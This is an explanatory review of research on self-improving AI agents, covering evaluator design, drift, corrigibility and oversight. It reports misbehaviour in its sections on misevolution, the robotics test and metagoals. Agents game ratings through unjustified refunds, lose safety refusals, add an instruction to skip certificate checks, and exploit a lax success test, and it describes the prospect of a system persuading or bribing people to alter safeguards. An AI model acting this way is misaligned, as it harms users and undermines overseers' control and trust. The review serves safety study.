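The meta agent could change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the language model, within a time limit for each round. It could not change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or the rule for picking parents from the archive. That rule gives each agent a weight:

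w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its weight. If m is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.12. The rule therefore favours agents with high scores but also gives more weight to those with few children.

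### Results on two tasks

On the programming exercises, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they lacked its coding-specific instructions. Their score rose from 14 to 34 per cent on the training tasks and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

The main experiment combined two other tasks in the same runs. For paper review, the agents read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. For reward design, they wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on functions for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The obvious function, which rewards height directly, trains the robot to stand tall, although jumping would take it higher.

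Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and tested the best agents on tasks not used in the search. The table gives median scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
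| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the hyperagents learned about judging papers. The starting program scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the early gain came from learning the format. At one point a hyperagent accepted 99 per cent of papers and judged 49 per cent of them correctly, which suggests that always answering "accept" in the right format would score about 0.5. The existing reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better baseline, and it lies inside the hyperagents' confidence interval.

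With the first meta agent left unchanged, the median score for paper review was still zero after 100 rounds, so letting the system edit its meta agent clearly helped. But the first meta agent had almost no guidance. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to the new tasks, it did not score significantly lower than the hyperagents. The experiment therefore shows that self-modification can replace some human engineering, but not whether it can surpass that engineering.

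Without the archive, each new program replaced its parent, however badly it performed. At least one such run did well at paper review, but the median was zero. This is direct evidence that keeping old versions helps, because a program without an archive can still make good changes but cannot go back after a bad one.

The differences between the hyperagents and the first three alternatives were significant at the 5 per cent level by the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. But with only five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of that test cannot give a probability below 6.25 per cent, even if every pair favours the same method. The experiments also used language models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might need less help from the code around them.

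### What the meta agents added

Some of the changes made the programs better at monitoring themselves. One meta agent wrote a tracker that compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before, which can reveal a gradual decline. Another change added a memory file where the program stored its conclusions about past changes for later versions to read.

One such file records a swing from accepting too few papers to accepting too many. Generation 55 accepted only 25 per cent of papers, with 63 per cent accuracy. Generation 64 accepted 53 per cent, with 61 per cent accuracy. By generation 66, the program accepted 94 per cent and its accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent. In its notes, the program attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and the next revision added explicit grounds for rejecting a paper. The delivery planner's tuner overcorrected in a similar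 way when it turned a shortage of vans into a surplus. Here the program could use its memory to detect the swing, but nobody tested whether its explanation was correct.

### Moving the improver to a new task

A program that scores higher may have a better task agent, a better meta agent or both. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues moved one hyperagent from each of the five runs to a task new to all of them, marking solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to gains that took many generations.

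Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to produce better task agents, but could not change itself. In one condition, the researchers moved both parts of the hyperagent. In two others, they moved only one part and used the original version of the other. The gains in test score were:

| Part moved | Gains in the five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
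| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Moving only the meta agent produced nearly the whole gain. Every run with a moved meta agent and the original task agent did far better than every run with neither part moved. This is the study's best evidence that the improver itself had improved and that what it learned was useful beyond the original tasks. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, had a median gain of zero when moved to the same task.

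The starting program again could not produce answers in the required format. The transferred meta agents turned it into one almost as good as an existing grading program written by people, which scored 0.670 on the test. Repairing a broken program may need different skills from improving a good one. The comparison also matched the number of rounds but not the amount of computing. An evolved meta agent could make more calls to the language model in each round, which may account for some of its advantage.

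In a further experiment, the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds on the marking task. Programs that started from a moved hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. Earlier self-improvement had given the program a head start, but the difference in final scores was not significant, so the experiment did not establish that gains from one run compound in the next. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

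They also tried using a moved meta agent to improve the hand-written marker. After 200 rounds, the marker's test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, but the average size of its errors barely changed. The new marker was better at recognizing partly correct solutions but worse at recognizing fully correct ones.

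### Opening the rule for choosing parents

A preliminary experiment also let the program edit the rule for picking parents. The rule initially picked parents at random, and each choice used the newest agent's version of the rule. Within a few rounds, agents in every run had developed some form of a known method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Later versions also increased this bonus when progress stalled.

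The median score across paper review and reward design was 0.428 when parents were chosen at random, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. None of these differences was significant. The program could rediscover standard search methods, but there is no sign that it improved on a careful human design. Letting the program edit the rule also removes some protection, because a faulty new agent could steer the whole search towards bad parents.

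*Metaⁿ* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to a hyperagent, which closes the chain of improvers into a loop. Its program has a fixed meta-operation, the operation that produces improvements, and builds depth by applying this operation to its own earlier outputs. Every chain of improvers therefore ends in the same fixed operation.

### Better improvers or only better products?

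Most studies of self-improving programs measure the final program. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why a good final program is weak evidence that its improver got better. Suppose the delivery planner's old tuner raised punctuality by ten points in January, and its rewritten tuner raised it by two points in June. The new tuner could still be better, because the easy gains were gone by June. An unchanged tuner can also start producing larger gains when it reaches a strategy that is easier to improve.

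More runs of the same kind may not settle the question. If the current strategy always determines which tuner the planner has, each strategy appears with only one tuner, and the records fit equally well with the choice of tuner making no difference. Chen and colleagues prove this and recommend a swap test, in which the old and new improvers start from identical copies of the same program and spend the same budget, and researchers compare the programs they produce. Starting from two different programs with equal scores is not enough, since one may have much more room for improvement.

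One review searched preprints up to October 2026 and examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. The new method did better in 22 of the comparisons, but only four of the 26 studies ran a swap test with a matched budget.

One of the four, MetaRSI, applied its updated improver and its original improver to separate copies of the same system. The updated improver raised the score by 7.2 points and the original by 4.9. Another, STOP, found that its self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker language models. A system called AIDE² also ran a swap test, in which a program the system had discovered finished at 0.780 and one written by people finished at 0.782. Its designers called the result inconclusive and did not claim a better improver.

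Most of the other comparisons do not directly test whether an improver gets better as it runs. Seven studies compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, as the main hyperagents experiment did. This shows whether an editable improver helps over a whole run, but it does not directly compare an early improver with a later one, because the two runs soon work on different programs. Metaⁿ beat OpenEvolve, a different method, with the same amount of computing. That result can help someone choose between the two, but it does not show that Metaⁿ became better at making improvements as it ran.

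Chen and colleagues also objected that the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* moved the task agent together with the meta agent. The November 2026 version answers this objection with a test that moves them separately. The question of how much computing power is needed remains open.

Even the evidence for better products is often weaker than it looks. Suppose a program with a greedy gate tries 99 changes that make no real difference. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the program will adopt about four of the changes, and its score will appear to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Testing on tasks not used in any choice exposes such false gains, but only 54 of the 90 studies clearly did this. Only 20 tested the results of two or more independent runs of the whole process.

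Real gains can also shrink outside the tasks that guided the search. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on 60 programming tasks, but the resulting program gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. In a robotics study, a loop accepted new skills only after they passed several tests, including one on a held-out task, but it never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object counted any position inside a sphere as a success, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

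A language model helped with most of the audit's classification, and when its results for a random sample differed from a human coder's, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Among the self-described recursive studies in that sample, 45 per cent used entirely separate test tasks, compared with 60 per cent in the full set, and 14 per cent tested repeated runs, compared with 22 per cent. The full-set percentages are therefore probably too high. A study without a swap test gives no direct evidence of whether its improver got better.

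### AI laboratories as self-improving systems

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so a laboratory, including its staff and models, is a self-improving system in the wider sense. Models can do much of the research without speeding up the whole process, especially if people still have to choose the projects and check the results. The share of work done by models is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory has become better at improving its models. A swap test would require the laboratory to develop the same model twice, once with older AI assistants and once with newer ones, which would be extremely expensive.

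## Changing the criterion, and drift over many revisions

Hyperagents can rewrite their own improver, but they cannot change the evaluator that scores them, so they cannot correct any mistakes in it. The delivery planner has the same limitation. Its tuner and reviewer might get better every month at raising a score that ignores drivers' overtime. A system that could revise its own criterion would not have this limitation, but it would need a way to decide whether a new criterion was better than the old one.

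### The evaluative lock

Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock. If a system uses its old criterion to judge a new one, it will adopt only replacements that score well by the old one. If it uses a third criterion, that one also needs a justification. Using the new criterion to judge itself doesn't help, since almost any criterion would pass that test.

Suppose the planner's current strategy earns 800 points a day under the present score, and an alternative with shorter shifts earns 780. The current strategy needs 40 hours of overtime a day and the alternative needs 10. If the score also subtracted two points for each hour of overtime, the current strategy would earn 720 and the alternative 760. Which strategy ranks higher depends on the score used, and comparing these totals cannot show which score is better.

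People face the same problem when experience changes their values. A lawyer who cares most about her career might spend a year looking after her sick father, miss a partnership as a result, and come to care more about her family than about promotion. The year was a mistake by her old standard and one of her best decisions by her new one. A friend might point out that she is happier now, but happiness is a third standard, and she might once have thought it less important than achievement.

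She may also have had a deeper standard all along. If she wanted a career only because she expected it to give her a life she would not regret, she learned a better way to get such a life that year, and her criterion did not change. Koch draws a similar distinction for a therapy that treats people's beliefs about their own thinking. A patient who stops believing that worrying protects her has revised a strategy. She has revised a criterion only if she used that belief to judge other changes in how she thinks.

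Criteria can still change despite the lock, and Koch describes three ways this can happen. Circumstances can alter a criterion without anyone deciding to, as the father's illness did. People can commit themselves to an experience without knowing what they will value afterwards. A program can try a new criterion on a copy of itself, though it would then judge the copy by its old criterion. But under Koch's principle of local evaluative closure, any guarantee about such a change holds only relative to the standard used to judge it.

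### Replacing the evaluator but keeping an anchor

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. Its name comes from a biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the hyperagents program, it keeps an archive of programs that can edit themselves, but each of these also contains evaluators that grade the work, and its meta-agent can rewrite the evaluators as well. Only the code that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed.

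The search changes evaluators in four steps:

1. It divides its run into epochs. One frozen evaluator grades all the work in an epoch, so the grades are comparable.
2. During the epoch, the meta-agents also produce new evaluators. The search tests these on an anchor, a fixed set of trusted judgements such as conference decisions on papers or human marks for mathematical proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it scores higher on the anchor. A tie leaves the old one in place.
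4. The search erases every record that depended on the replaced evaluator. It keeps the agents, and any scores that came from other tests.

The planner could use this method to judge whether a route plan treats drivers fairly. Its anchor might be 500 old plans that experienced dispatchers had graded by hand. Without erasure, a program graded by a lenient evaluator could outrank a better program graded by a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the archive's ranking, and the rank correlation between the old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or above. With erasure, the ranking changed and never returned to the old order.

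Regrading could take a lot of computation, so the search regrades old work only when necessary and makes each epoch longer than the last. If an epoch ends each time the total number of evaluations doubles, a search with 1,000 evaluations reprocesses at most 2,000 records, compared with about half a million if it regraded everything after each evaluation.

### How much a replacement can lose

Let Q(e) be the score that evaluator e would get on the whole anchor. The search may estimate this from a sample. If every estimate is within η of the correct value and the new evaluator has the highest estimate, then

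Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The search's estimate can be at most η too high for the new evaluator and at most η too low for the old one, so a replacement can lower the real score by at most 2η. With η = 0.02, that limit is 0.04. For example, a new evaluator with a real score of 0.77 and an estimate of 0.79 could replace one with a real score of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.78, a loss of 0.03.

The bound covers a single replacement, so ten replacements with the same η could lower the anchor score by 0.4 in the worst case. Designers can prevent these losses from adding up by keeping earlier evaluators among the candidates, because the winner is always within 2η of the best candidate. Testing every candidate on the whole anchor removes the estimation error, and the anchor score then rises with every replacement.

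Q measures only agreement with the anchor. An evaluator can match all 500 of the dispatchers' grades and still misjudge plans unlike the ones they graded. Using the same anchor to choose among many candidates makes this more likely, for the same reason that reusing test items made the statistical gates unreliable.

### What the changing evaluators achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared their program with a version of hyperagents that searched more efficiently than the original but kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, their best coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 75.0 per cent for the fixed-evaluator search. Both searches could run the benchmark's own tests, so the evolving evaluator's code reviews only supplemented a reliable measure. On the shorter Polyglot exercises the lead was smaller, 71.7 to 69.9 per cent.

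Writing scientific papers has no such tests. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the papers from the fixed-evaluator writer and 38.8 per cent of those from the new program's writer, with about the same amount of search. A longer search raised the new program's figure to 40.5 per cent. One of the four reviewers came from the new program itself, but without that reviewer the averages are 25.7, 42.0 and 43.7 per cent, so the gain does not depend on it. The greater weakness is that no human reviewer saw any of the papers. The writers learned to satisfy AI reviewers, which may share blind spots, but nobody has shown that the papers were better science.

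On Olympiad-level proofs, the new program's best prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, a hand-built pipeline averaged 4.07, and the fixed-evaluator prover averaged 3.73. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so chance could explain these differences. The hand-built pipeline earned full marks more often.

The fixed-evaluator search had produced a reviewer biased towards AI-written papers, which it accepted at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. In the new program, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80 per cent of the anchor's decisions, a smaller share than the lenient reviewer did.

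The researchers made this correction after deciding that the earlier acceptances were mistakes, though some of those papers may have deserved acceptance. Rewarding reviewers for rejecting them also changes the standard for replacing a reviewer, so the 2η bound no longer limits the loss on the anchor alone.

In Koch's terms, the anchor is the third criterion, used to approve each change of evaluator. Its justification comes from the people who chose it, and the search never revises it. If the conference reviewers whose judgments the anchor relies on undervalued papers that reported negative results, evaluators would score higher by learning to undervalue them too. The designers could choose a new anchor, but they would face the evaluative lock themselves.

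### Loops without an anchor

Suppose the planner had no anchor and replaced its evaluator whenever the old one approved of the new one, and that each new evaluator gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as its predecessor in 99 per cent of cases. If the changed verdicts fell at random each time, the fiftieth replacement would agree with the original evaluator in only about 68 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This is an example of drift, the gradual movement of behaviour or criterion over many changes that each passed the gate.

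A language model that grades its own output is in a worse position, because its errors need not be random. Iacob and colleagues cite earlier research finding that language models recognize their own writing and favour it. Training on such grades in a loop would push the model further towards whatever it already overrates. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which the scores a system used to accept its updates rose while its answers became less correct, according to an external check.

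### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift as it happened. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, improve its work for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks, drawn equally from benchmarks of programming, school mathematics and truthful question-answering. Their Goal Drift Index compares the current output with that of the initial model, combining changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They chose the weights using human judgements of drift on a small set of trial runs, and used the same runs to set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

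| Task type | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The index rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off below the threshold. One stopping rule would have helped to keep the averages low, because it halted work on any task whose index passed the threshold. The average for truthfulness stayed below the threshold even though the model broke the rules 170 times, including 91 cases of fabrication. The index measures how much the output has changed, so it can stay low when a small change makes an answer false, and rise when the model correctly rewrites a faulty program.

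Sahoo and colleagues also contradict themselves on how often the process settles, reporting in one place that 27.5 per cent of tasks converged and in another that 91.5 per cent did. Their results show that engineers can track changes in output over many cycles, but are weak evidence that the changes stay within safe limits.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement has unintended and possibly harmful results.

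To study changes to the model, they used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks and learns by solving them. They tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of this training. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

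Memory could have a larger effect without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before the tasks to 54.4 per cent with its notes in the prompt. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9 per cent.

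Another agent handled simulated customer-service requests for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A monitor designed to detect steady decline would have given almost no warning.

In the workflow experiment, a search procedure improved how an agent organized its programming work over 20 rounds. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them into one, but the last step tended to select the most detailed answer, even when that answer was a malicious program.

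The tool experiments measured carelessness more than drift. Agents built on eight leading models of the time made or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most cautious of six models rejected them only 7.28 per cent of the time.

These experiments show that several kinds of self-improvement can weaken safety, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. In one set of memory tests, for example, the researchers wrote the misleading experiences themselves. The self-improvement methods were also designed to improve task performance, so an update that made the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests could pass as long as the agent's task score rose.

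Later work suggests that a harmful change may persist after its original cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who gave a hyperagent tasks that used untrusted security certificates. The meta-agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, which presumably gave them no reason to remove the instruction.

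### A simple model of drift

Whether such errors disappear, persist or grow depends on what each version does with the errors it inherits. Let x be the size of the error, in whatever units suit the system, and suppose that each round of revision changes it as follows:

xₜ₊₁ = k xₜ + d

Here d is the new error that each round introduces. The factor k is the fraction of the old error that survives. With k = 0.8, each version removes a fifth of the error it inherits. With k = 1 it passes the error on unchanged, and with k above 1 it makes the error worse. Starting from no error, with d = 0.01, the results are:

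| k | Error after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 |

When k is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − k), which is 0.05 for k = 0.8. When k is above 1, the error grows exponentially, like the worst-case losses of the imperfect agents that Tětek and colleagues studied. More careful revisions then give little protection. With k = 1.05, the error reaches 2.1 at round 50, and halving d to 0.005 would delay that only to about round 63.

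An anchor can bring k below 1 for the errors it measures, because the gate then favours versions with fewer of them. The certificate instruction behaved more like an error with k = 1, since the clean benchmark did not detect it. The experiments do not provide enough data to estimate k for any real system. The model also treats k as constant, so it cannot describe a sudden collapse like the refund agent's.

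### Would a corrigible system correct its own errors?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible system would have k below 1 without needing a perfect anchor. A corrigible system accepts its overseer's corrections and helps the overseer make them.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his contrast between two kinds of agent. Agents in general prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists, and it grows if later agents also copy their values imperfectly. In the model, this corresponds to k being 1 and d being above zero. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so each generation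 should remove some of the remaining error.

If Christiano is right, designers only have to specify human values closely enough for the system to be corrigible. A system that started with an error of 0.5 and had k = 0.8 would be down to about 0.1 after ten rounds. Christiano calls the set of starting points from which the error shrinks like this a basin of attraction.

But a basin has an edge. Suppose that k is 0.8 while the error is below 0.3, and 1.05 above that. The system can recover from many small mistakes, but one that pushes the error past 0.3 starts a growing drift. For the planner, this could be an update that breaks the code through which it receives the manager's corrections. Christiano allows for this, since he claims a corrigible system will stay on course only as long as it doesn't jump to a completely different part of the landscape, but he doesn't show how far away the edge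 is.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that people and AI systems can correct only the errors they detect. It compares AI development to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak that appears there, but the tests will not reproduce a storm at sea after ten years of wear. To prepare for the storm, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI system would face a comparable change after it had helped run many research projects, improved its own design and thought at length about its aims.

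The model can represent this objection by splitting the error into visible and hidden parts. Suppose the visible part has k = 0.8 and d = 0.01, while the hidden part has k = 1 and d = 0.001. After 50 rounds, each part is about 0.05. After 500 rounds, the tests still measure an error of 0.05, but the hidden error has grown to 0.5.

A corrigible system would want to reveal its hidden errors, but it might not know about them. The essay gives the example of a person who discovers a desire only when it becomes achievable. An AI system could likewise be honest about its aims today and find different ones after further reflection. Correction can even hide an error. If engineers train a system on examples of its bad behaviour, the behaviour may stop because the training removed its cause, or because the system learned to pass tests based on those examples.

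The essay concludes that development by this kind of trial and correction is almost certain to fail, which is a much stronger claim than its argument supports. The argument relies on imagining ways a design could pass every test and fail later, and the essay says this may produce too many implausible faults. Better methods for inspecting a model's internals could also move some errors from the hidden part to the visible part. According to the essay, this would help, but the benefit would probably run out quickly. Neither side has measured how much error stays hidden, so the objection is a good reason not to assume that k is below 1 for every kind of error.

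The overseer's preferences may change as well. Suppose the planner explains its plans so persuasively that the manager gradually stops caring about overtime. The planner's error stays small relative to what the manager wants now, but keeps growing relative to what he wanted at the start. An anchor made of his early judgements would reveal the difference, but it could not show whether the planner had misled him or he had learned something. This is another case of the evaluative lock, with the manager in the lawyer's position.

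### Goals that slow their own change

Using an anchor also assumes that designers can keep it fixed. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts this will work for systems at or beyond the human level. He expects the changeable parts of a system to develop in ways that bypass the fixed ones, and thinks a capable system could persuade or bribe people to alter a supposedly unchangeable component. He proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

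The simplest metagoal requires each change of goals to be smaller than the last by a factor c, which is less than 1. If G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N the interval between comparisons and D a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, the rule is:

D(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × D(G(t), G(t − N))

With c = 0.8 and a first change of 0.1, the second change must be below 0.08 and the third below 0.064. The changes add up to less than 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5, so the goals converge. In practice, random influences would keep disturbing them, and Goertzel expects small fluctuations to remain.

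The rule controls how fast the goals move but not where they end up. A planner that started with a faulty score could obey the rule by hardly changing the score. The remaining fluctuations can also add up, because the rule compares each set of goals only with the one before. If they happened to be all in the same direction, changes of 0.01 would move the goals by a distance of 10 over 1,000 intervals.

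Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that a system with this metagoal will tend towards a single stable pattern of behaviour wherever it starts. According to the theorem, if a process brings every pair of starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to one final point. But the metagoal does not ensure that different starting points come closer together. One planner might start out aiming for punctuality and another aiming to save fuel, and both could make smaller and smaller changes while keeping their different goals for ever.

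Goertzel presents his proofs as sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. The metagoal might be too weak to influence the system, for example, or rare shocks might overwhelm it. The system might also gradually find ways round it, or the measure of distance might omit something important. If the measure ignored overtime, the planner could stop giving overtime any weight and the measure would show no change.

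In more flexible versions, the system may also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, as long as those changes shrink too. It uses the old measure to judge how far the new one has moved, which is the first option in Koch's lock. Another version lets goals keep changing but limits how fast they change. That would give people more time to notice a change they disliked, although a limit of 0.01 per interval still allows a total change of 1 after 100 intervals.

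### The last piece of alignment work

More capable AI systems might find hidden errors that people can't. Some researchers hope to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, so that it keeps up with AI systems that improve themselves. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that fully automating this research is close to a contradiction in terms, because people would still have to build an aligned AI to do it, and building that AI would be "the last bit of alignment work we do".

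After that, nothing people did would affect the outcome. The automated researcher and the systems it supervised would form one system, which would either be aligned with humanity or not. Conitzer allows one possible exception. If the researcher could simulate human beings faithfully, it could in effect keep asking people for their views. No current system can do this, and a less faithful simulation would depend on a learned model of people, the sort of component that designers would already have tried to get right when they aligned the system.

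Conitzer doubts that people could do this last piece of work well. In the past two years, leading AI models have shown several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated, and researchers discovered them by staying involved. He calls relying on an automated process a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it would be better than no process if recursive self-improvement went ahead anyway.

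His argument applies only if people withdraw completely. If the AI proposed corrections for people to check, they could still find mistakes in it later, provided they could still understand the proposals and had time to consider them. Christiano's claim, if correct, would also make the last piece of work easier, since a roughly corrigible researcher would go on to remove its own remaining errors, although nobody would be left to check whether it was doing so.
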